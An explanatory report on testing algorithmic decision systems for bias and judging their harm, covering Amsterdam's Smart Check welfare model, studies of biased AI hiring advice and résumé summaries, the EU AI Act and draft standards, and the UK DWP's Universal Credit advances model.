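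The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found two weaknesses in these records. The outcome label, "investigation-worthy", depended partly on staff judgment, as the city admitted. Over half of the training cases also had this label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

Such a mismatch can distort the scores. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases are investigation-worthy but only 7% of new applications are, and that the two sets are otherwise alike:

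1. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27.
2. The odds for a typical case are 1 in the training data and 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075 among new applications.
3. The corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

A score that seems to mean "more likely than not" would then be right about one time in eleven.

### The measure and the first gap

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

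| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure was the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged. It was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, while the false positive rate was 70% higher. The two measures differ because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not warrant investigation. The table implies that this proportion was 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones, so the city's measure made the gap look smaller. Dutch applicants were worse off by the last measure in the table. The city rejected that measure because, in its view, it tested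 efficiency rather than the effect on vulnerable groups.

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before launching a model, and found that, unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

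### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct only the gap by nationality. It changed how much each past case counted in training. A made-up example with 100 people in each group shows how this works:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
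| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 50%. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

Reweighting nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between these two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked results for parents. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a model can meet a fairness constraint in a great many ways. Two models with equal results by nationality could therefore treat parents quite differently.

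### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The groups it disadvantaged had also changed:

| Who did the screening | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
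| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Roughly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The project team wanted about another year to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their errors were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

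The city's public description of the model, on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch Algorithm Register, is more favourable. It states that, on almost all sensitive characteristics, the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now", where "now" refers to decisions by caseworkers. That was a fair summary of the tests before the pilot, at least by the city's chosen measure. The page still made this claim when it last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot. It marks the model as out of use but does not give the pilot results.

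The pilot doesn't show whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with, but according to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. The register lists a pilot planned for April to July, while Lighthouse Reports places it between June and August.

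### What could explain the reversal

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live applications, which fits the calculation above. This would explain why the model flagged too many people, but it doesn't readily explain why the disadvantage shifted from one group to another. Raising the threshold might not have reversed that shift.

Reweighting can't have reversed the gap between men and women by itself. After reweighting but before the pilot, the model still wrongly flagged men more often, so something else must have changed between the two tests. The reweighted model had produced roughly equal results by nationality on the earlier data. Reweighting could have overcorrected in the pilot if nationality was less closely related to applicants' other characteristics than it had been in that data.

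The methodology gives no group sizes or confidence intervals for the pilot gaps, but the total number of applications allows a rough check of whether they could be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a false positive share 22% higher for women would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18% of all the men. With shares of 10% for men and 12.2% for women, for example, z would be only 1.4. A model with no real difference by sex could plausibly show a small gap against men in one test and against women in the next. The nearly twofold gap by nationality in the first test is harder to attribute to chance.

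An application was labelled a false positive if staff decided that it had not warranted investigation. Staff made this judgment as an exercise before the pilot, but during the pilot it affected real cases. If they became more lenient towards some groups, the measured errors would change even if the model's flags did not. The gaps between groups in the pilot ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which is a reason to check the labels but not evidence that they were wrong.

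The first set of applications came from the second year of the pandemic, and the people who applied in 2023 may have had different jobs, savings or housing. The city could check this by comparing the 15 inputs from the two periods, which requires no outcome labels.

The published results therefore distinguish the excess of flags from the reversal and rule out reweighting as the sole cause of the change by sex. They don't distinguish between the effects of new applicants, new labelling standards and chance. Running both versions of the model on the same pilot applications would isolate the effect of the correction, although outcome labels may be missing for people only the first version would have flagged. To check the labels, two employees could independently judge a sample of applications without knowing which the model had flagged.

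### Running tests on data that outsiders can't see

Amsterdam gave reporters the model, its code and its documentation, but European data protection law barred the city from sharing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead wrote tests, which city officials ran on the real data, returning only totals.

These totals were counts of correct and incorrect predictions for eight characteristics in the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. The reporters used them to calculate measures the city had not chosen, which is how they found the growing gap in wrong flags and the disadvantage for parents, which the city's documents did not mention.

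The reporters had to trust that the totals were genuine, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. Because the totals covered only one characteristic at a time, the reporters couldn't tell from them how the model treated migrant women, a group that the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city about. An auditor using this method should request totals for combined groups from the start, along with counts at several thresholds.

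Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### How people use biased advice

Smart Check flagged applications but did not reject them. According to the register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Such steps can remove a model's errors or add new ones. For example, if a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and staff dismiss 40 flags in the first group and 10 in the second, they investigate 60 people in the first group and 90 in the second.

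Staff may also simply follow the model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people in the US, who screened applicants for 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. Names and memberships in student and cultural groups signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

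Participants did the first round without advice. In the next three, in random order, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers took the moderate bias from résumé rankings by three real models, including GritLM, and reversed it for some participants. This table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates and only one of the others:

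| AI recommendations | Eight high-paid jobs | Eight low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| All favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| About 75% favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| All favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

With moderately biased advice, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted completely one-sided advice a little, but still mostly followed it.

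These percentages are not selection rates. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who ignored the unqualified candidate always chose two from one group and one from the other. Where the percentage was 90%, white candidates had a selection rate of about 95% and the others about 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without advice, the ratio for the same jobs was about 0.99.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by some of them. One-sided advice that matched racial stereotypes about high- and low-paid work shifted their choices by only about 4 points on average, while one-sided advice that contradicted the stereotypes shifted them by about 49 points. The researchers suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily. Choices were about 13 points less stereotypical among participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between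 race and status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters would follow a model. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the advice, and the task was short, paid, timed and online. The analysis also excluded 774 of the 2,300 rounds, 345 because participants chose the unqualified candidate and 429 because of an error in the recommendations. Still, prior hiring experience made no detectable difference. An employer that counts human review as a safeguard therefore needs evidence that its own reviewers catch biased advice, for instance from a training exercise that includes some deliberately skewed recommendations.

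### Passing the test and failing in use

A model can also affect a decision without recommending anything. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) studied small language models that summarised résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job and gave each one a typically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Five models then summarised every version.

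The standard test scored each summary by how much of its wording matched a reference summary from a larger model. Every model's scores were nearly equal across the four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer might have chosen it as both accurate and fair. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and used Llama's summaries, it selected white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2%.

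To find the source of the gap, the researchers had Llama summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The gap shrank considerably, so most of it came from the summaries rather than the simulated manager's reaction to the names. In one pair of summaries written by a third model, the one for "John Harris" was longer and more positive than the one for "Diego Hernandez", and only Harris got the interview. Yet Hernandez's summary had the higher standard score, at 0.42 against 0.33, because that score measures how well a summary matches a reference, not whether it makes someone sound employable. Measures of tone, length and job-related words were better at identifying the more biased models.

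Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% is not an estimate for real hiring, because no human recruiter took part. The experiment does show that decisions can be unequal even when quality scores are equal.

Their other experiments varied the conditions of the test:

- **Who writes the test questions.** The researchers used seven models to write questions meant to provoke offensive answers about women from four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked worst across the seven sets of questions as a whole, but best on the set written by Mistral-7B.
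- **What came earlier in the conversation.** Gemma-2-9B gave fewer toxic answers about gay people than Gemma-2-2B when the question came first. It gave more when the question followed several exchanges about mathematics or health.
- **What settings the user chooses.** An image generator produced similarly sexualised pictures of women from four ethnic groups at a low value of one setting. At higher values, its pictures of Latina women became far more sexualised than the others.

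These models are now old, so their rankings are weak evidence about current ones. The results still give an organisation reason to test models with the settings, conversation lengths and downstream decisions it expects in practice.

### What monitoring must record

Live monitoring can detect changes that no test before launch could have predicted, but only if the organisation keeps the right records for each case:

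| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Group labels, including how many are missing | Comparing groups, alone and in combination |
| Model version, threshold, prompt and settings | Separating a change in the model from a change in the people |
| The model's output, the staff decision and the reason for any override | Finding out whether staff reduce a gap or widen it |
| Appeals and their results | Finding wrong decisions that staff missed |
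| Outcomes, including those of a random sample of unflagged cases | Measuring both kinds of error |

An audit in Barcelona illustrates the problem of missing records. The city's employment service, Barcelona Activa, uses commercial software to search for candidates, and its analysts then draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Over that period, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3.

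Nobody can say why the results changed, because the service didn't record which candidates the software left out or why analysts chose the people they did, and the vendor kept its matching method secret. The cause could be a change in the software, the analysts or the candidates. The service also didn't systematically find out whom employers hired, and 24% of the records had no entry for gender. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing selection rates can't detect their exclusion, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

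Appeals need careful interpretation because some people are more likely to appeal than others. Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 100 people in each of two groups. If 30 people appeal in one group and 10 in the other, and all of them win, the agency will record three times as many errors in the first group. The agency should therefore also review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

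Repeated checks cause false alarms, just as comparing many groups does. If there is no real gap and the model is tested monthly at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Monthly samples are also small. At the pace of Amsterdam's pilot, a month would bring roughly 265 men and 265 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a monthly test could reliably detect a gap only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18% of the women. Monthly figures can prompt a closer look, but the organisation should use several months of data from the same model version to decide whether to stop, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait. Before launch, it should decide how large a gap would make it pause the model and what would replace the model.

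## How bias tests are used in formal risk assessments

An organisation needs to know how a gap between groups affects people before it can decide how large a gap should make it pause a model. Formal risk assessments address this with a sequence of steps borrowed from product safety. The table applies these steps to the earlier example of a welfare fraud model, which wrongly flagged 33.3% of honest claimants in group A and 12.5% in group B.

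| Step | Question | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could cause harm? | The model flags honest claimants |
| Probability | How often does this happen, and to whom? | To a third of honest claimants in group A and an eighth in group B |
| Severity | How bad is it for them? | Their payment arrives late |
| Acceptability | Is the risk within limits set beforehand? | Depends on the agency's limits |
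| Control | What would reduce it? | A better model, faster checks, or payment during the check |
| Residual risk | What remains after that? | Shorter delays, plus any new problems the control creates |

The bias test answers most of the second question and very little of the others.

### From a gap to an estimate of harm

If each flag delays a payment by 10 days, multiplying 10 days by each group's false positive rate gives an average delay for honest claimants of 3.3 days in group A and 1.25 days in group B. The group A average combines the two thirds of honest claimants who are not delayed with the third who are delayed by 10 days.

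To estimate the total harm in each group, the assessor multiplies three numbers:

harm = honest people screened × false positive rate × average harm per wrong flag.

The test supplied only the middle one. The table adds made-up figures for an agency that screens 50,000 people from each group every year:

| | Group A | Group B | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants screened | 30,000 | 40,000 | Caseload and estimated fraud rates |
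| False positive rate | 33.3% | 12.5% | Bias test |
| Honest claimants flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | Calculation |
| Total delay, at 10 days each | 100,000 days | 50,000 days | Payment records |
| Share with no savings | 60% | 30% | Survey or benefit records |
| Honest claimants flagged who have no savings | 6,000 | 1,500 | Calculation |

At an agency that screened 1,000 people from each group, the same test result would mean 300 wrong flags a year instead of 15,000.

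The last two rows deal with vulnerability. Someone without savings may miss the rent because of a late payment that would only inconvenience someone with savings. If wrong flags are equally common among people with and without savings, 20% of honest claimants in group A are both wrongly flagged and without savings, compared with 3.75% in group B. The false positive rate is 2.7 times as high in group A as in group B, but this more serious harm is over five times as common.

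An average delay can also hide the worst cases. If nine in ten wrongly flagged people wait 4 days and the tenth waits 64, the average is still 10 days. The agency can reverse part of the harm by paying the money later, but it can't reverse an eviction. The bias test counts each of these people as one false positive, regardless of how much the delay harmed them.

The assessor should also compare the uncertainty in each input. With 1,000 people per group in the test, the 95% interval for group A's false positive rate is about 30% to 37%, or 8,900 to 11,100 wrong flags a year. If the agency has never timed its checks and the average delay could be from 5 to 20 days, the total delay in group A could be from 50,000 to 200,000 days. Timing the checks would improve the estimate far more than testing the model on more people.

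### Limits, controls and what remains

Suppose the agency decided before the test that honest claimants in any group should lose no more than one day on average, and that the averages for the two groups should differ by no more than half a day. The model exceeds both limits.

The agency then promises to finish every check within two days. If every wrong flag now causes a two-day delay, the average delay falls to 0.67 days in group A and 0.25 days in group B, which is within both limits. Repeating the bias test would still give 33.3% and 12.5%, because the control made each error less harmful without changing how often errors occur.

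A new model can also equalize error rates without reducing the harm to group A. Suppose its false positive rate is 12.5% in both groups, but flagged people in group A wait 27 days because many of them need documents from abroad. The average loss in group A is then 0.125 × 27 ≈ 3.4 days, slightly more than at the start. The agency therefore needs to measure delays separately for each group.

The residual risk after the two-day promise includes the burden on 15,000 honest people a year who must still prove that their claims are genuine. It also includes new risks from the promise, because staff who are short of time might approve more fraudulent claims or refuse more honest ones, and refusing an honest claim does more harm than delaying it.

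### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires this kind of assessment for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Most of the duties apply to the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and others apply to the deployer, which uses it.

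| Part of the 2024 Act | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | Examine the data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
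| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Before first use, describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong |

None of these articles specifies a fairness measure or a maximum gap. Article 10 concerns data, but a model can treat groups differently even when its training data represent them well, so a provider also needs to test the model's results. Article 27 requires a description of specific risks but no statistical test.

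Estimating harm requires information from both the provider and the deployer. The provider can measure error rates, but the deployer knows how many people it will screen, what happens to those the model flags and how well they can cope. Most private employers don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, even though recruitment tools are high-risk. When they use these tools, there may be no one who has to combine the two sets of information.

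The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to delay these duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Discrimination and data protection laws apply in the meantime.

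The amendments also make it easier to obtain group labels. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could exclude some groups from a service.

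Article 4a allows an organisation to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. DLA Piper notes that the organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity or religion, so an organisation may be unable to get the labels it is allowed to use.

### The draft European standards

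Technical standards will provide much of the detail that the Act leaves out. Once the EU formally publishes a reference to a supporting standard, regulators will presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, for comment. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), follows the product-safety sequence described above. The provider must set objective criteria for an acceptable risk, analyse both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate and evaluate the risks, test the system, apply controls in order of preference, and keep collecting information after the system is on the market. The provider must also judge each residual risk and the overall residual risk. Risks that are acceptable separately might not be acceptable together if they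 all fall on the same people.

The draft requires criteria but does not set acceptable levels of risk. A single limit is unlikely to suit both a résumé screener and a medical device, but without one, two providers with identical test results can reach opposite conclusions. If one company allows an average delay of four days and the other allows one day, the fraud model would pass at the first and fail at the second. A regulator would then have to examine how each company chose its limit. The draft includes an annex on objective evidence for these choices.

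The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself, so a provider can't treat the cost of a lawsuit as the harm and accept a gap because few claimants are likely to sue.

A companion draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. The two drafts have to work together because a provider needs a way to measure bias before it can compare the result with a limit. The "pr" in both numbers marks them as drafts, so their requirements could still change.

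### Whether rights can be weighed like other risks

Some critics reject risk assessment for decisions that affect people's rights. Access Now, a digital rights group, argued in 2021 that the EU should base its regulation of AI on rights instead of risks. Multiplying probability by severity treats harm as something that can be added up across people, but each person holds rights individually.

Suppose one system delays 10,000 people's payments by one day each, and another delays payments to 100 people from a single ethnic minority by 100 days each. Both cause 10,000 days of delay, so they get the same score. If the second system also saved the agency more money, a simple cost-benefit comparison would favour it.

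European human rights law also involves weighing competing interests. Governments can limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The European Union used this reasoning when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, while accepting that the ban limited freedom of expression. Under European discrimination law, a neutral rule that disadvantages one group can be legal if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judging whether a measure is necessary requires knowing how many people it harms, how badly, and what else would work.

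The objection is convincing against a single score, but assessors still need estimates of harm. An assessor can first ask whether the law forbids the design, for example because it treats people worse for their race. If it does, no savings can justify it. Otherwise the assessor can estimate the harm to each group separately, including the longest delays, and use the results to judge whether the measure is proportionate. prEN 18228's drafters seem to have recognised part of the problem, since they wrote separate guidance on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

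### The UK's test of its benefit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a bias test and the judgement it made from the results. Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025.

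Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored these requests for risk of fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that the model refers high-scoring requests to caseworkers, who decide whether to pay. Payment stops until the caseworker responds.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, with no more than one per claimant. DWP compared how often the model referred each group, and how often caseworkers then refused the advance, which DWP counted as a correct referral. It published each result as a ratio to the largest group:

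| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
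| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

All the differences were statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The figure for people aged 66 and over is extreme, but they made up 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

DWP tested only age out of the nine characteristics protected by UK equality law. Claimants can answer optional questions about the others, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of the claimants referred by the model had done so. This rule guards against misleading results from incomplete data, but it leaves DWP with no published evidence on race, sex or disability. DWP could have asked a random sample of referred claimants for this information and followed up those who didn't reply.

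### Problems with DWP's reading

DWP treats a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It reasons that the model then refers a group at a rate that matches how common fraud is in that group. But the second ratio measures fraud only among the requests the model referred, not among all the group's requests.

For example, suppose 2% of requests in one group and 1% in another are fraudulent. In each group, the model catches half the fraud and half its referrals are correct. It therefore refers 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, matching their fraud rates. The referral ratio is 2 and the correct-referral ratio is 1. These ratios are close to the result for non-UK nationals, which DWP called inconsistent.

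Referrals of non-UK nationals were wrong about as often as those of UK nationals, but this does not show that the model is unbiased. It referred requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, so the share of requests that were legitimate but still went to a caseworker was also more than twice as high. For people aged 55 to 65, this share was more than 2.8 times as high as in the comparison group, because the model referred them more often and a larger proportion of those referrals were wrong.

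The result for couples looks worse than DWP's label suggests. The model's referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as its referrals of single claimants (a ratio of 0.24). Comparing hit rates can't prove that the model applied a stricter standard to couples, because people far from the threshold affect the average. But the ratio for couples deserves at least as much attention as the 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65, which DWP treated as a problem.

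The outcome labels are also uncertain. If an honest claimant can't produce the right documents and a caseworker refuses the advance, DWP counts the referral as correct. If this happens more often in one group than in others, the model will look more accurate for that group than it is.

DWP also did not publish the underlying referral rates. A referral ratio of 2.27 could mean that the model referred 2.27% of one group and 1% of the other, or 45.4% and 20%. Without the rates, an assessor can't estimate how many people the gap affects.

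### How DWP judged the model proportionate

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate. It also decided to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies. Besides the test results, it weighed four things:

- **The amount of fraud.** DWP estimated that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25.
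- **The model's effectiveness.** Its referrals uncovered fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample of requests.
- **Safeguards.** Caseworkers make every decision, don't see the score and don't know whether the model made the referral. Some of the requests they check are low-risk ones chosen at random. A refused claimant can apply again.
- **The effect on honest claimants.** When a caseworker approved a referred request, the median delay was one day.

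DWP built the comparison sample for its effectiveness figure by combining random low-risk and random high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, counted equally, the model's own referrals make up half of the sample. The ratio could then never be more than 2, even if none of the low-risk requests were fraudulent. DWP must have weighted the sample to resemble all requests, or used "equal proportions" to mean something else, but its description doesn't make clear which.

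Even if the 2.9 is right, it doesn't reveal how often referrals are wrong. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior official, reported that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 of the model's referrals over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. Combining this with the 2.9 gives a rough idea of the possible scale:

| If this share of requests is fraudulent | Share of referrals that are correct | Referrals a year | Legitimate requests referred a year |
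|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (£60 million out of £0.8 billion) | 22% | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 80,000 | 78,000 |

The real figures could lie outside this range because the 7.5% is a share of money and the calculation treats every refusal as fraud. But in both rows, most of the people the model refers have done nothing wrong, and their number differs almost tenfold between the rows. DWP could work out the actual number from its records.

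A median delay of one day gives little information about the people who wait longest. If 60% of people waited one day and the other 40% waited three weeks, the median would still be one day. The median also leaves out honest claimants whose requests caseworkers refused.

The benefits attributable to the model are modest. The National Audit Office puts its savings at £4.4 million over three years. DWP states in its assessment that the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half, but Schofield attributes most of the reduction to other controls. According to the letter, DWP also has no formal random programme for measuring exactly how many requests are fraudulent, so it infers the total from wider statistics.

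DWP compared the model with only two alternatives: doing nothing, and asking every claimant for evidence before paying. It did not report on options in between, such as a higher threshold, faster checks or a different model. It also did not set in advance the largest gap it would accept. It called ratios outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25 "notable", but a ratio outside that range did not determine whether the model could stay in use. The referral ratios for non-UK nationals and four of the five age groups were outside it.

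The judgement may still be right, because a short delay to a repayable loan is much less serious than a long benefit suspension, and caseworkers check every referral. But the published evidence doesn't establish that the total harm is small, or that the model's benefits outweigh it.

### What auditors and campaigners found

The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, concluded that the model was referring too many older claimants and non-UK nationals. The main text of *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* adds that people the model refers have to find and supply extra evidence, a harm that DWP's delay figure leaves out. DWP could not tell the auditors what the model cost to build and run, because it had not separated those costs from its other spending on data analysis. So nobody outside the department can compare the costs with the £4.4 million in savings.

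The auditors also report that DWP carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024 but kept it confidential, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked for the results, DWP showed them to members in a private briefing in June 2025. It published its newer analysis the following month.

Campaigners have questioned the benefits and the missing data. Trendall (2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*) reports that Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, thinks the small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and may be using that untestability as an excuse. DWP has since published a transparency record for the model but withheld details in 17 fields,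 again citing the risk of fraud.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into concerns that the model discriminated by nationality. It closed the case on 6 August 2026 with no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, which assured them that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. The IMA concluded that EU citizens covered by the withdrawal agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

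That assurance rules out only the direct use of nationality. Other facts in the claim can still lead the model to refer non-UK nationals more often, and DWP's test found that it referred them more than twice as often. The two findings also cover different groups, since DWP's figure combines all non-UK nationals and the IMA considered only those with rights under the agreements. The classified evidence might explain why this smaller group faces no extra risk, but the public can't check whether it does.

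DWP's published ratios may already be out of date because of the planned retraining. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" due that year would give details of the changes. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about this assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. To show whether retraining worked, DWP would need to repeat the comparisons for the new model and publish the actual rates as well as the ratios.

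### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

DWP left out the kind of options that US lawyers look for in a search for less discriminatory alternatives. In the US, an employer whose practice serves a real business need can still lose a discrimination case if it refused to adopt another practice that would meet that need with less adverse impact.

Such a search is often worthwhile because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well while making different mistakes. A developer who stops at the first accurate model may never learn that a fairer one was available. The search has five steps:

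1. Decide what the model must achieve, and how much performance the organisation would give up for a smaller gap.
2. Build many candidates by varying the inputs, the outcome label, the threshold and the weight given to each past case.
3. Measure performance and the gap between groups for each candidate.
4. Choose a candidate that meets the performance requirement and has a smaller gap.
5. Test that candidate again on data that played no part in the choice.

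Here is a made-up search for the fraud example, with 600 fraudsters in the test data and a 10-day delay for each flag:

| Model | Fraudsters caught | Average delay for honest people, group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 450 | 3.3 days | 1.25 days |
| Same model without address history | 441 | 2.5 days | 1.25 days |
| Current model with a higher threshold | 330 | 2.0 days | 0.75 days |

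If the agency had decided to accept a 2% loss in fraud detection, the second model would qualify and the third would not. Both reduce the gap between the groups to 1.25 days. The third model is better for honest people in both groups, but it misses 120 more fraudsters than the current one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each fraud costs and how much harm a delay does, and the bias test didn't supply either input.

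The AI Act asks providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A record of the models a provider tried, with their bias test results, helps show whether it did so. A provider that hasn't searched for a model with a smaller gap is only guessing when it attributes the gap to different base rates. The minimum combined gap that Smola and Smola derived can help check that guess.

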